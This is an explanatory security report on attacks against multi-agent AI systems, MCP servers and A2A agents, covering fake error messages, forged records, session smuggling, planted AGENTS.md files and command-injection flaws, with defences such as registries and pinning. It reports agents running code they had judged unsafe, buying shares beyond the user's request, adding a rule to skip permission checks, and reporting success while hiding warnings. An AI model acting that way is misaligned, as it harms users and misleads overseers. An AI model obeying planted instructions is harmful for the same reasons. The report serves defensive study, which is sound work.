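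The researchers first had to learn how the application passed on requests. In one mode the supervisor handles every request, and in the other a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist agent. To find out which mode was in use, the researchers wrote a message that produced a different answer in each.

They then asked the supervisor for a general description of what the specialists could do. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its agents, but it answered, and the researchers could infer each agent's role from the answer. Knowing the roles, they could address a message to a particular specialist and ask the supervisor to forward it unchanged.

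The last stage was to make the specialist act. One agent described its tools and the inputs they required. The solar panel agent, which should open support tickets only for panel faults it cannot resolve, opened a false ticket asking for a refund and free credits. Whether anyone would have paid the refund depends on who processes such tickets.

Unit 42 ran its attacks with Bedrock's optional protections off and found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon suggested turning on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped all the attacks. That is a good reason to use the guardrail, but the researchers had written their prompts for a system without it. Costello's attack succeeded with ServiceNow's equivalent protection on, so a filter that stops one set of prompts may still miss others.

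### An error message that leads to code execution

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied teams of harmless agents in which the attacker controlled only a file or web page. When the user asked the team to open the file, the file-reading agent found a false error message instead of normal content. The message said that access was denied and that the file had to be run as a program. The agent passed this on to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, and the orchestrator told a third agent to run the file, which would give the attacker a command line on the user's machine.

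The researchers tested three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent, including a fixed order with no orchestrator. They ran each combination of set-up, model, input, error message and user request ten times. To avoid real damage, they made the agent that executes code record a marker and stop just before running the attack.

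The main experiment used a web page that led the agents to download a malicious file. The paper gives average success rates of 45 to 64% across the five set-ups. However, its AutoGen averages for the web page and for a malicious file already on the machine seem to be swapped. The rates for individual models imply 67 to 77% for the web page and 58 to 64% for the file already on the machine. Other versions of the attack worked less often in AutoGen. A page that contained both the message and the program succeeded in 19 to 22% of runs, and a screenshot of the message in 27 to 36%.

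The same models behaved very differently when a user asked directly for the malicious action:

| Model | Refused a direct request | Ran the code on a direct request | Ran the code after reading the web page (range across set-ups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 43–100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 14–88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 2–60% |

The often-repeated finding that agents pass on requests they would refuse from a user is therefore based on the two OpenAI models. The Gemini models never refused the direct request, so their results provide little evidence about refusals.

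### Why a refusal did not stop the team

Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing content from information about the work, such as status reports and error messages. An orchestrator uses that information to decide which agent to call next. The false error exploits this by presenting the attacker's command as an obstacle to the user's own request. The agent that runs code then receives the command from the orchestrator as an apparently routine step, which the researchers call laundering the request.

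The researchers also tried three older prompt injection wordings, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. A system can therefore pass a test that uses familiar wordings and still fail when the instruction looks like a fault report. They treat their own attack as a separate category, but the false error fits the usual broad definition of prompt injection.

An agent that recognised the danger did not always protect the others. In one CrewAI run, an agent reasoned that running the file could be unsafe, practised a "safe" way of reading on a dummy file, and then ran the real one. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the agent responsible for running code ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but told the orchestrator only that it had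 succeeded.

These runs suggest a weakness in how teams of agents handle refusals. The orchestrator, whose job is to find another way when a step fails, treats one agent's refusal as an ordinary failure. To stop the task, the system would have to handle safety refusals differently.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports a simpler test from July 2025, in which one agent asked a second agent, which had terminal access, to run a malicious command. Every model tested complied, although the request contained no prompt injection. The paper suggests that models apply different security policies to other agents than to people.

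### Evidence from newer models

Triedman and colleagues tested models released in 2024. No one appears to have directly repeated their tests on 2026 models, but several recent experiments address parts of the question.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in November 2026. They planted forged records in a folder of documents and asked questions that the genuine records answered. Each forgery had two signs that it was false: it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had. The main model searched the folder itself in some runs and had to rely on a cheaper model's report in others.

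The table shows how often each arrangement led to the forged answer across 180 questions. The first forgery was a note by a supposed senior archivist, and the second combined several kinds of false document.

| Product and forgery | Main model alone | Cheaper model alone | Main model relying on cheaper model | Main model relying on a model of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
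| Claude Code, combined documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The errors therefore appeared when a cheaper, weaker model read the evidence and a stronger one relied on its report, not whenever work was delegated. For the combined documents, the main model in Claude Code always noticed the missing reference line when it read the forgery itself, but the cheaper model mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. The main model gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the 84 that did not mention it. Even a report that includes the warning is less effective than reading the document.

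The title overstates the result somewhat. Even without delegation, Codex's main model accepted another forgery, a notice of correction, in 172 of 180 cases, so a strong reader does not always protect the system. Delegation made a large difference only for forgeries that the main model could detect. The experiment also forced the main model to delegate, and in Claude Code it removed the tools the model could have used to check the files. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking a fact takes a single search.

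This experiment measured wrong answers rather than code execution. Wang and Mannby found that explicit instructions to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection, failed wherever they tried them, while a plausible record often succeeded. For the purchasing assistant, a sub-agent's report that a supplier has changed its bank details may now be more dangerous than a hidden command to send money.

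Other results from 2026 also give little reason to think that newer models have solved the problem. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) built a web page that gets an agent to reveal the roles of the other agents in its system. The attacker then uses those roles to make the agents hand a task back and forth until the system stops doing useful work. The attack has no effect on a single agent. Against teams running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, it succeeded 80% of the time on average, and none of the three models detected it without extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack, detecting it 92% of the time. Warnings in the prompt cut the success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only modestly.

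Researchers disagree about whether the model or the arrangement of agents matters more. Malla and Siby found that resistance depended mostly on the model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that the arrangement mattered more in fixed pipelines running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-mini. Attacks on the planning agent succeeded 81 to 86% of the time with all three models, because the other agents acted on the poisoned plan before anyone verified it. The findings could both be right, since the attacks differ. A model that recognises a suspicious web page may still have no reason to doubt a plan from the planning agent.

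*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives lower figures for a system of six agents. Injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks through the user interface.

### False and exaggerated agent cards

In all these cases the agents themselves were honest. Under A2A, an agent may also choose a partner that an attacker runs, and its main evidence about that partner is the agent card the partner wrote.

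Unit 42 lists four ways to misuse a card, which correspond to the attacks on tool descriptions. The card can contain instructions for the model that reads it. It can imitate a legitimate agent's name and skills. Its owner can change the card, or the agent behind it, after others trust it. The skills and example requests on the card can encourage callers to send more information than the task needs, including credentials.

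A card can also overstate an agent's skills. It might list currency conversion for every bank in Europe when the agent actually passes the work on or invents a rate. A2A hides an agent's tools and methods from its callers, so the purchasing assistant could not check the listed skill before sending the job. A cryptographic signature on the card can prove who issued it, but not that the agent has the skills it lists.

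Unit 42 lists possible attacks without measuring them, and there seem to be no published figures on how often agents choose a partner because of a false agent card. The closest evidence comes from ToolTweak, which got models to choose a tool more often by rewording its description. Rewording an agent card would probably have a similar effect, though its size is unknown.

Choosing the wrong agent does more harm if the orchestrator also gives that agent a position of trust. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studies how the identity displayed for an agent affects the authority it receives. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol had one sub-agent add a rule to a memory file telling agents to skip permission checks for system directories, and had another verify the change. The verifying agent confirmed the rule's wording and position but did not assess its effect on security. The orchestrator later stopped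 before reading the machine's password file. The failure came from how the orchestrator divided the work, since all the sub-agents in this run carried truthful labels.

### Manipulation during an A2A conversation

An attacker's agent can behave well until another agent starts talking to it. Unit 42 calls its version of this attack "agent session smuggling". It works because an A2A task can involve several messages and both agents remember the earlier ones. The remote agent inserts its own questions or instructions between the request and the expected answer.

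Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant delegates market research to a malicious research assistant. In the first, the user asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant replied with a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer.

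In the second demonstration, the research assistant presented extra steps as requirements for processing the request. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares with its `buy_stock` tool, although the user had only asked for news. The user still received a normal news summary. Unit 42's developer interface displayed the intermediate messages, but an ordinary chat window would probably hide them.

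A2A worked as specified in both demonstrations. Unit 42 reports no success rates for them and says it has not seen the attack in real use. The demonstrations still show why authenticating the other agent is not enough, because the research assistant was the agent that the financial assistant had meant to contact.

According to Unit 42, MCP servers are less suited to this attack because they usually handle isolated calls and do not use a model to adapt their replies. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because an MCP server can also answer a call with a question, and its operator can put a language model behind it. But a long exchange of questions is normal between A2A agents and would look more unusual from an MCP tool such as a currency converter.

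Unit 42 mainly recommends requiring human approval for sensitive actions, through a channel the model cannot influence. It also proposes comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the conversation if it drifts too far. That comparison should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news request. It would be less likely to catch the first demonstration, because a research assistant can have good reasons to ask which companies the client owns.

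### From a tool to another agent

If a company uses both MCP and A2A, an attacker may be able to move from one protocol to the other. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls this "protocol pivoting". The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. In one of its scenarios, an attack starts with a tool and ends with an agent that has greater privileges. In another, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one to gain access to tools.

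The June internet draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes how an attack can spread from one agent to another. An agent reads an injected instruction and calls an MCP tool that can reach an internal service. It then delegates a task to a second agent, which treats the request as coming from a trusted agent and interacts with an outside service on the first agent's behalf. Because the second agent inherits the first one's trust, a remedy would have to reduce authority with each handover.

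The draft describes this sequence but does not demonstrate it, and lists it as an area for further analysis. It expired on 3 December 2026, after six months without renewal. By then, its recommendation that servers wait for the opening handshake was out of date, because MCP had dropped that handshake in July.

Mohiuddin's October 2026 findings concern the first part of the chain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had each repaired the same type of flaw after hearing from Mohiuddin. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

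The flaw, known as server-side request forgery, occurs when an MCP server accepts all or part of a web address from an agent and sends a request there without checking where the address leads. The server often sits inside a company's network, so it can reach machines that an outsider cannot. Anyone who can influence the arguments the agent sends can use the server to contact those machines.

Google's response is the best documented. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) confirms the flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox, rates its severity 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin with finding it. The toolbox followed redirects without checking their destination, so a request that began at a permitted address could end at an internal one. The record lists no known exploitation. The fix checks the destination against lists of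 allowed and blocked addresses and guards against a domain name whose address changes after the check.

The other responses come from Mohiuddin's account, as Stanciuc reports it. JPMorgan had two tools for fetching documentation, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched from any address. The bank confirmed the problem and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted the relevant settings to Google's own hosts.

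These repairs support Mohiuddin's argument that the mistake is structural, since teams with separate code made it independently. They do not confirm that an attack can pass from one agent to another, because each organisation fixed a flaw in a single server. In the press, Antipov (2026) went further than the evidence with the headline *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP's trusted connections"). The two flaws the article names, in Google's toolbox and in a Rapid7 server, both concern how a server handles its input.

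According to Mohiuddin, five MCP servers belonging to US federal bodies still had unresolved findings in October, including one that handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

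## How a connection or a call becomes code running on a machine

Mohiuddin's findings concerned servers that sent requests to whatever address an agent's argument gave. An attacker gains more by choosing which program a machine runs. Text in a tool argument or a settings file is only data until it reaches an interpreter, a component that carries out text as instructions. The interpreter is usually a command shell, which runs typed commands, or the operating system function that starts programs. Triedman and colleagues reached an interpreter by misleading a team of agents, but attackers often don't need to mislead a model, because ordinary software passes their text along unchecked.

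| Route | Where text becomes a running program | Missing check | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local server | The client runs a command from its settings | Who wrote the command | LangFlow, Letta |
| Tool argument | A tool puts the argument into a shell command | Whether the argument can start something else | A GitHub assistant |
| Developer tool | A local program starts whatever a request names | Which program or web page sent the request | MCP Inspector, AutoGen Studio |
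| Connection | The client opens an address that the server supplies | Whether it is a web address | mcp-remote |
| Instruction file | The agent adds a server to its own settings | Whether a person approved the server | Codex, Windsurf |

### The command that starts a local server

MCP clients reach remote servers over the web. A client starts a local server itself, as a program on the same machine, and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. This method is called the STDIO transport, and it needs a command in the client's settings. If the purchasing assistant used a local currency server, the entry might look like this:

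```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "currency": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["currency_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client runs the command and then tries to exchange MCP messages with the program it started. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, covers the case where that program isn't an MCP server. The client reports an error, but only after the program has run.

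The owner of a machine can already run any program on it, so a command the owner wrote gives nobody new access. The risk arises when a product accepts the command from someone else. LangFlow, IBM's open-source framework for building AI workflows, gave any visitor a session token, which let the visitor add a local server and choose its command. OX told LangFlow's maintainers in January 2026, and they acknowledged it directly in March. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its servers still accepted local ones. OX altered a request on its way to Letta and ran commands on the company's production servers.

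Flowise, a tool for building agents, already guarded against this problem by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX Security got around these safeguards in one step because one of the permitted commands, the package launcher `npx`, has an option that runs any other command.

OX lists ten entries from this research in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Three of the ten products had patches when OX published: LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) and DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015). The list gives no version numbers, and it repeats Bisheng's CVE number for another product, Jaaz, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* also lists Flowise as patched.

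### Protocol flaw or developer's duty?

OX calls the behaviour a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP, because the official libraries in every supported language start whatever program they receive. It asked Anthropic to change the libraries, which would have passed the protection on to every product built with them. Its suggestions included having developers define the permitted commands in advance for users to choose from, and requiring developers to set a flag before the library will run arbitrary commands.

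Anthropic declined. According to OX, it called the behaviour expected and the design a secure default, and said that developers are responsible for cleaning the input. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that LangChain and Microsoft took the same position. Their main argument was that a universal standard should be flexible and not limit what developers can start.

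The maintainers are right that starting a program is not a defect in itself. A client can't launch local servers without running commands, and a library can't determine from a command who wrote it. Penligent, a security vendor, also says the danger lies in how untrusted text reaches the launch function. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, finds OX's report worth reading but its technical finding narrower than the headline suggests. The attacker must first control the command, a condition that is easy to miss in OX's summary, where OX says the flaw allows command execution on any system with a vulnerable implementation.

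OX has a good point about the libraries, though. It made more than 30 disclosures to projects that had repeated nearly the same mistake, and the libraries gave those projects' developers no warning. A flag would force a developer to make a deliberate choice, and a reviewer could search the code for it, but it would not block an attack. A list of permitted command names would protect less than OX suggests, as its own bypass of Flowise shows. The list would also have to specify the permitted arguments.

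So the vulnerabilities are in the products that let strangers write the command, and their developers have to fix them. MCP's maintainers could still make the mistake harder to make, and "expected behaviour" is a weak reason for not doing so.

### Arguments that reach a shell

A remote server needs no command in the client's settings, but its tools may start programs. Suppose the currency server looks up a rate by inserting the currency code into a shell command. The tool's schema requires only that `to` be a string, so it allows characters that have a special meaning in a shell. A value that contains one can end the intended command and begin another.

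The server should therefore accept only values that fit the tool's purpose, such as three capital letters. It can also run the program without a shell and pass each argument separately. A tool built to run commands can use neither measure, so its developers tend to rely on filters.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these filters failed. A team from IBM Research tested a proprietary assistant that analyses bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. Its terminal tool accepted only listed commands, refused certain options and blocked redirection of output. Two of the listed commands, `find` and `sed`, can start other programs through lesser-known features. The developers had banned one such feature of `find` but missed another.

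An attacker needed only permission to open a bug report. GitHub's formatting can hide text from a human reader while leaving it in the raw version, which the assistant read. When the repository's owner asked for an analysis, the hidden instruction led the assistant to run the attacker's command, and the testers obtained a command line on the machine hosting the assistant.

### Developer tools that trust their own computer

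Many developer tools accept requests only from the computer they run on and treat a request's local origin as evidence that the developer sent it. This is poor evidence because a browser on that computer also runs code from the web pages it opens, and that code can send requests to the tool.

MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers, has a web interface and a proxy that starts local servers on the developer's machine. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy required no credentials and ran the command given in the request. A malicious website open in the developer's browser could therefore send a request that ran a program on that machine (CVE-2025-49596). Version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, requires a session token and checks which site a request comes from.

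A developer who avoids malicious websites might still run an agent that visits them. In 2026 Microsoft described an attack of this kind on AutoGen Studio, its interface for prototyping teams of agents. The researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. When the agent opened the attacker's page, a script on the page contacted the Studio's MCP connection point, and the Studio started the calculator under the developer's account. It would have started any other program the script specified.

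The model only had to open the page. It did not have to follow an instruction on it, so a model that ignores injected text would offer no protection at that stage. Three checks were missing:

- **Origin.** The Studio accepted any connection that appeared to come from a local address, including one from an agent's browser.
- **Login.** The login system skipped the MCP paths because its developers expected the MCP code to do its own check. That code had none, so turning on a login for the rest of the Studio did not help.
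- **Command.** The Studio ran the command contained in the connection address without comparing it with a list of allowed programs.

Microsoft's explanation of the origin check is puzzling. A browser normally reports the address of the page making a request, wherever the browser runs, so a page on an outside site should have failed the check. Microsoft calls its demonstration a controlled local proof of concept, and a page served from the same machine would have passed. The check was weak in any case, because a program that isn't a browser can report any origin, and some agents write and run such programs.

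The flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch on GitHub after the MCP feature was added and before the fix in commit b047730. The published package, version 0.4.2.2, never included the vulnerable connection point. AutoGen Studio itself now stores the command under a random identifier, rejects unknown identifiers, and sends MCP requests through the normal login check. These changes don't limit which programs it can start, so a developer who leaves the login off has less protection. Microsoft separately advises developers to list the permitted programs and to run a browsing agent under a user account other than their own.

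### A command in place of a login address

Some client programs can start local servers but can't connect to remote ones. The adapter mcp-remote lets them reach remote servers by running on the user's machine like a local server and forwarding messages.

If the remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote asks the operating system to open that address in a browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check that the server had sent a web address, so a malicious server could send text that Windows would execute as a command. JFrog, the security firm that found the flaw, could also start programs on macOS and Linux, but with less control over their arguments. Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw, CVE-2025-6514.

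The attack takes place before the client asks for a list of tools, so a scanner would have no tool descriptions to read and a user would have no calls to approve. If an agent finds and connects to servers on its own, choosing the wrong server would be enough for the attack to succeed. A trusted server could also be dangerous over an unencrypted connection, because someone on the same network could replace its reply.

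### A file that registers a new server

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read an instruction file in the folder where the user starts them. Codex looks for a file named AGENTS.md, where developers normally explain how to build and test their project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

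*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file that looked like routine engineering guidelines but included, near the end, an instruction for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its settings. The command for starting this server used macOS's job launcher to install `function-color`, a malicious package from the npm registry. Forever says this kept the installation outside Codex's control. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would run the command again.

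Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation on the customer's computer. When the firm's researchers tried the attack, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. They attribute the high rate partly to the file's length and dull tone, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

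Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different attack for it. Their file asked the agent to send its traffic through a supposed company gateway, which gave them the user's login token. Markovic and David report that the agent changed the setting and leaked the token in about half of the tests, while VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports code execution in about half. Either way, the result is not comparable with the rate for Codex.

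How much danger the customer was in is also unclear. Forever showed that a website can save such a file without a click, but could not establish how this one arrived. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. The user must then start an agent in the Downloads folder, which Forever says happens at about half of its customers. David also says the malware campaign behind `function-color` targets Windows. The planted file used a launcher that exists only on macOS, so the package might have done little on that computer.

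There is no patched version to install, but a client could stop the agent from editing its own list of servers, or ask the user for approval in a dialog that the model can't answer. Forever is therefore too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic in arguing that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file works as designed. Claude Code normally asks for approval before the kind of change in Forever's test. OX's proposed flag would not help, because any client that starts the servers named in its settings would have to set the flag.

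For now, the main precaution is to start agents only in a specific project's folder. Deleting a planted file does not undo its effects, so the user also has to remove unfamiliar servers from the agent's settings and replace any login tokens that may have leaked.

OX found a similar gap in Windsurf, a programming environment. In the test, the user copied a prompt from a malicious website, and Windsurf's agent then added a server to the settings without showing the change. The server's command ran immediately (CVE-2026-30615). In April, OX's list showed no patch. OX also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but attacks on those required some action by the user.

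Attackers can also put such text in places other than instruction files and web pages. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack by the security firm Tenet that used a false bug report in Sentry, an error tracker. The attack succeeded 85% of the time against agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

### The same weaknesses in different systems

Eykholt and colleagues asked whether proprietary agents, which go through stricter reviews, avoid the flaws common in open-source ones. They found mostly the same kinds of flaws. In 2025, they tested the GitHub assistant and a platform on which customers build and publish their own agents. They also reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer.

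| Weakness | GitHub assistant | Agent-building platform | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | A filter that permitted commands could evade | None, because customers could run any Python code | Allowlists with complex rules that users can get wrong |
| Reliance on the user | Tagging a bug report counted as consent to every action | Customers were to add safeguards before production | Users must write and understand the rules |
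| Isolation | The container could reach copies of other repositories | Unrestricted outbound connections, and data that persisted between sessions | The main session runs outside the sandbox by default |

The GitHub assistant's developers relied most openly on the user's consent. They told the testers that an owner who tags a bug report consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent", but the owner could not see the hidden instruction.

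On the agent-building platform, the model identified code for opening a connection to the attacker as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. Customers could also bypass the model, and any safety training it had, by defining a tool in Python and running it from a debugging page.

Existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity either, because it checked for unusual behaviour from outside and the agents' actions came from trusted internal services.

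Because the GitHub assistant was poorly isolated, a mistake in its filter gave the testers access to other repositories. A sandbox could have kept them out of those repositories, even though it would not have corrected the filter.

Two products and one design review can't show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had the GitHub assistant's source code, which sped up their work, though they say a determined outsider could have learned the same things without it. The study is more useful as evidence that ordinary company review didn't catch familiar mistakes.

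### How many systems are exposed

OX extrapolated its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers from 7,000 that its researchers found on public addresses with the STDIO transport active, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The estimate is almost 29 times the number found, and OX does not explain the multiplier in its announcement. Tom's Hardware dropped the "up to" in the headline of *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* and reported 200,000 servers at risk.

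Even the 7,000 figure needs interpretation, because a local server has no network address of its own. A scan can find only the product that runs it, such as one of the 915 public LangFlow installations that OX located. Whether a stranger can set the command depends on the product, its version and its login settings. The 200,000 figure is best read as a rough guess at how many installations might have the risky feature, not as a count of machines an attacker could take over.

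Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 12,520 MCP services reachable on the public internet in April 2026. That count is weak evidence about their security. A firm that offers currency conversion to other companies' agents has to put its server on the internet, but it may require a login for every call. A service that lists its tools to anyone may still refuse to run them. One operator may also run many services, some of them only for testing.

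The count also leaves out local servers and servers inside company networks, which an attacker may be able to reach through an agent or a browser. MCP Inspector and AutoGen Studio were both vulnerable on machines that exposed no services to the internet. To show that an exposed service is dangerous, someone would have to confirm that it accepts calls without a login and that one of its tools can do harm. Testing this on a stranger's server could itself be an intrusion.

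Examining source code avoids that problem. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for vulnerabilities, then verified some of the results. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI reported were exploitable. The firm estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories, or 3.1 to 8.6%, contain an exploitable flaw. Most of the confirmed flaws allowed an attacker to run code, alter a database query, or reach files outside the intended folder. The estimate covers published code and gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server with thousands of users.

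## Checking a tool or agent before it is admitted

A company can refuse to let its agents use a tool until someone has examined it. The purchasing assistant could still find `convert_currency`, but the host would not load the description or call the server until the tool had passed. A useful examination establishes who publishes the tool, whether this is the version that was reviewed, and what the tool does when it runs. Signatures can help identify the publisher, and comparing the definition with a stored fingerprint can reveal a change. To find out what a tool does, someone has to run it or read its code, and the code is often unavailable if the server belongs to another company.

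### Allowlists and private registries

An allowlist names the servers, tools and agents that a host may use, and the host blocks everything else. A private registry is a searchable catalogue of approved entries with their versions and addresses. It becomes useful once a company has too many tools for anyone to remember.

An entry should specify the tool's name, publisher, version, and address or package. For a launcher such as `npx`, it should also specify the arguments. Otherwise, it leaves the gap that OX Security used against Flowise.

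In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency advises organisations to apply their strictest code review to MCP servers, run them locally where possible, and enrol them in a registry for internal use. It also recommends keeping an inventory of all deployed agents and tools, and regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers. The scans are needed because an allowlist works only on hosts that check it, and a developer can install a server on a laptop without asking anyone.

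### What the official MCP Registry verifies

The MCP project runs a public registry, which was still in preview in July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry holds only metadata: a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The code stays on package registries such as npm or on the provider's own machines.

The registry checks that publishers own the names they use. A server's name starts with a GitHub account or a web domain, as in `io.github.username/server` or `com.example/server`. According to the registry's project page on pkg.go.dev, a publisher can prove ownership by logging in to the GitHub account, publishing from an automated job in that account's repositories, or showing control of the domain through DNS or HTTP.

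A separate check connects the registry entry to the package. For npm packages, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the package's metadata to contain the server's registry name. This stops people from listing someone else's package as their own.

These checks would have only partly protected users from postmark-mcp, the package that copied their emails to its publisher. The publisher could not have listed it under Postmark's domain, but could have listed it under their own GitHub account with a name ending in `postmark-mcp`, and it would have passed every check. A person or model that looked only at the end of the name would have seen the name they expected.

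The registry leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted and usually leave the metadata available, so a marketplace has to act on the mark to protect its own users.

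This is a reasonable design for a public index, and the documentation says that hosts should use a marketplace or another registry that can do its own vetting, rather than use the official registry directly. An agent that searches the official registry and connects to the best match skips any such vetting.

The official registry does not accept private servers either, and its maintainers do not support running copies of its software. A company that follows the NSA's advice on internal enrolment therefore needs a different registry, which can offer the same programming interface so that existing hosts can use it.

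### A registry that only administrators can change

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) proposes a stricter registry for companies. Only an administrator can register tools and agents, so an outsider cannot squat on a name. Agents must prove their identity before they search, and the results include only tools they may be allowed to use.

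The security of this system depends on the administrator. In one of the paper's examples, a rogue administrator registers a malicious code analyser, states that it needs full access to every code repository, and changes the access rules so that other agents use it. Requiring two people to approve each entry would make this harder. The paper mentions this as an option, but its discussion of limitations assumes a trustworthy administrator.

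Each tool also receives a trust score, which can range from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the tool is up to date, how severe the known vulnerabilities in its components are, how well the vendor has fixed past problems, and whether anyone appears to be exploiting the tool. A text summariser in the paper has a score of 92. An agent can set a minimum score when it searches for tools, and an access rule can also require a minimum score.

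Narajala and colleagues give no formula or weights, so it is unclear what a score of 92 means or how much worse 80 would be. The factors also measure how well a tool is maintained more than whether its developer is honest. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was the newest release and had no known vulnerability until Koi Security examined it, so it could have scored higher than the earlier, harmless versions. A score like this could help a company avoid neglected tools, but it does not give the probability that a tool is safe. The paper leaves tests against simulated attacks to future work.

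### Pinning the approved definition

The NSA warns that a server can often gain new capabilities or access to new data after approval without anyone reviewing it again. Pinning partly addresses this by storing a fingerprint of the approved definition and comparing it with each new copy.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a standard function such as SHA-256 calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and even one changed comma produces a different one. For the currency tool, pinning would work as follows:

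1. At approval, the client writes the tool's name, description and schema in a fixed order with fixed spacing. Otherwise a server could change the hash just by listing the same fields in another order.
2. The client calculates the hash and stores it with the server's address.
3. After each new fetch, the client repeats the calculation before the model sees the description.
4. If the hashes match, the client loads the tool. If they differ, it withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text.

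| What the currency server does | Hash | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a sentence about a vendor's account number to the description | Changes | New review |
| Adds a parameter for the user's address | Changes | New review |
| Lists the same fields in another order | Stays the same | None needed |
| Starts passing every amount it receives to another company | Stays the same | The client notices nothing |
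| Returns a false rate | Stays the same | The client notices nothing |

The client should include any other part of the definition that reaches the model, since a server could otherwise put its new text there.

Pinning would have exposed the changed description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. In the postmark-mcp case, only the code changed, but the package ran on users' own machines, so they could have pinned the code too. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the line that copied their emails.

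The official registry supports pinned code for some package types. An entry for an MCPB bundle, a type of package hosted on GitHub or GitLab, must contain the file's SHA-256 hash. The registry does not validate this hash, but clients do before installation. An entry for a container image can identify the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, instead of by a tag, which the publisher can later attach to a different image.

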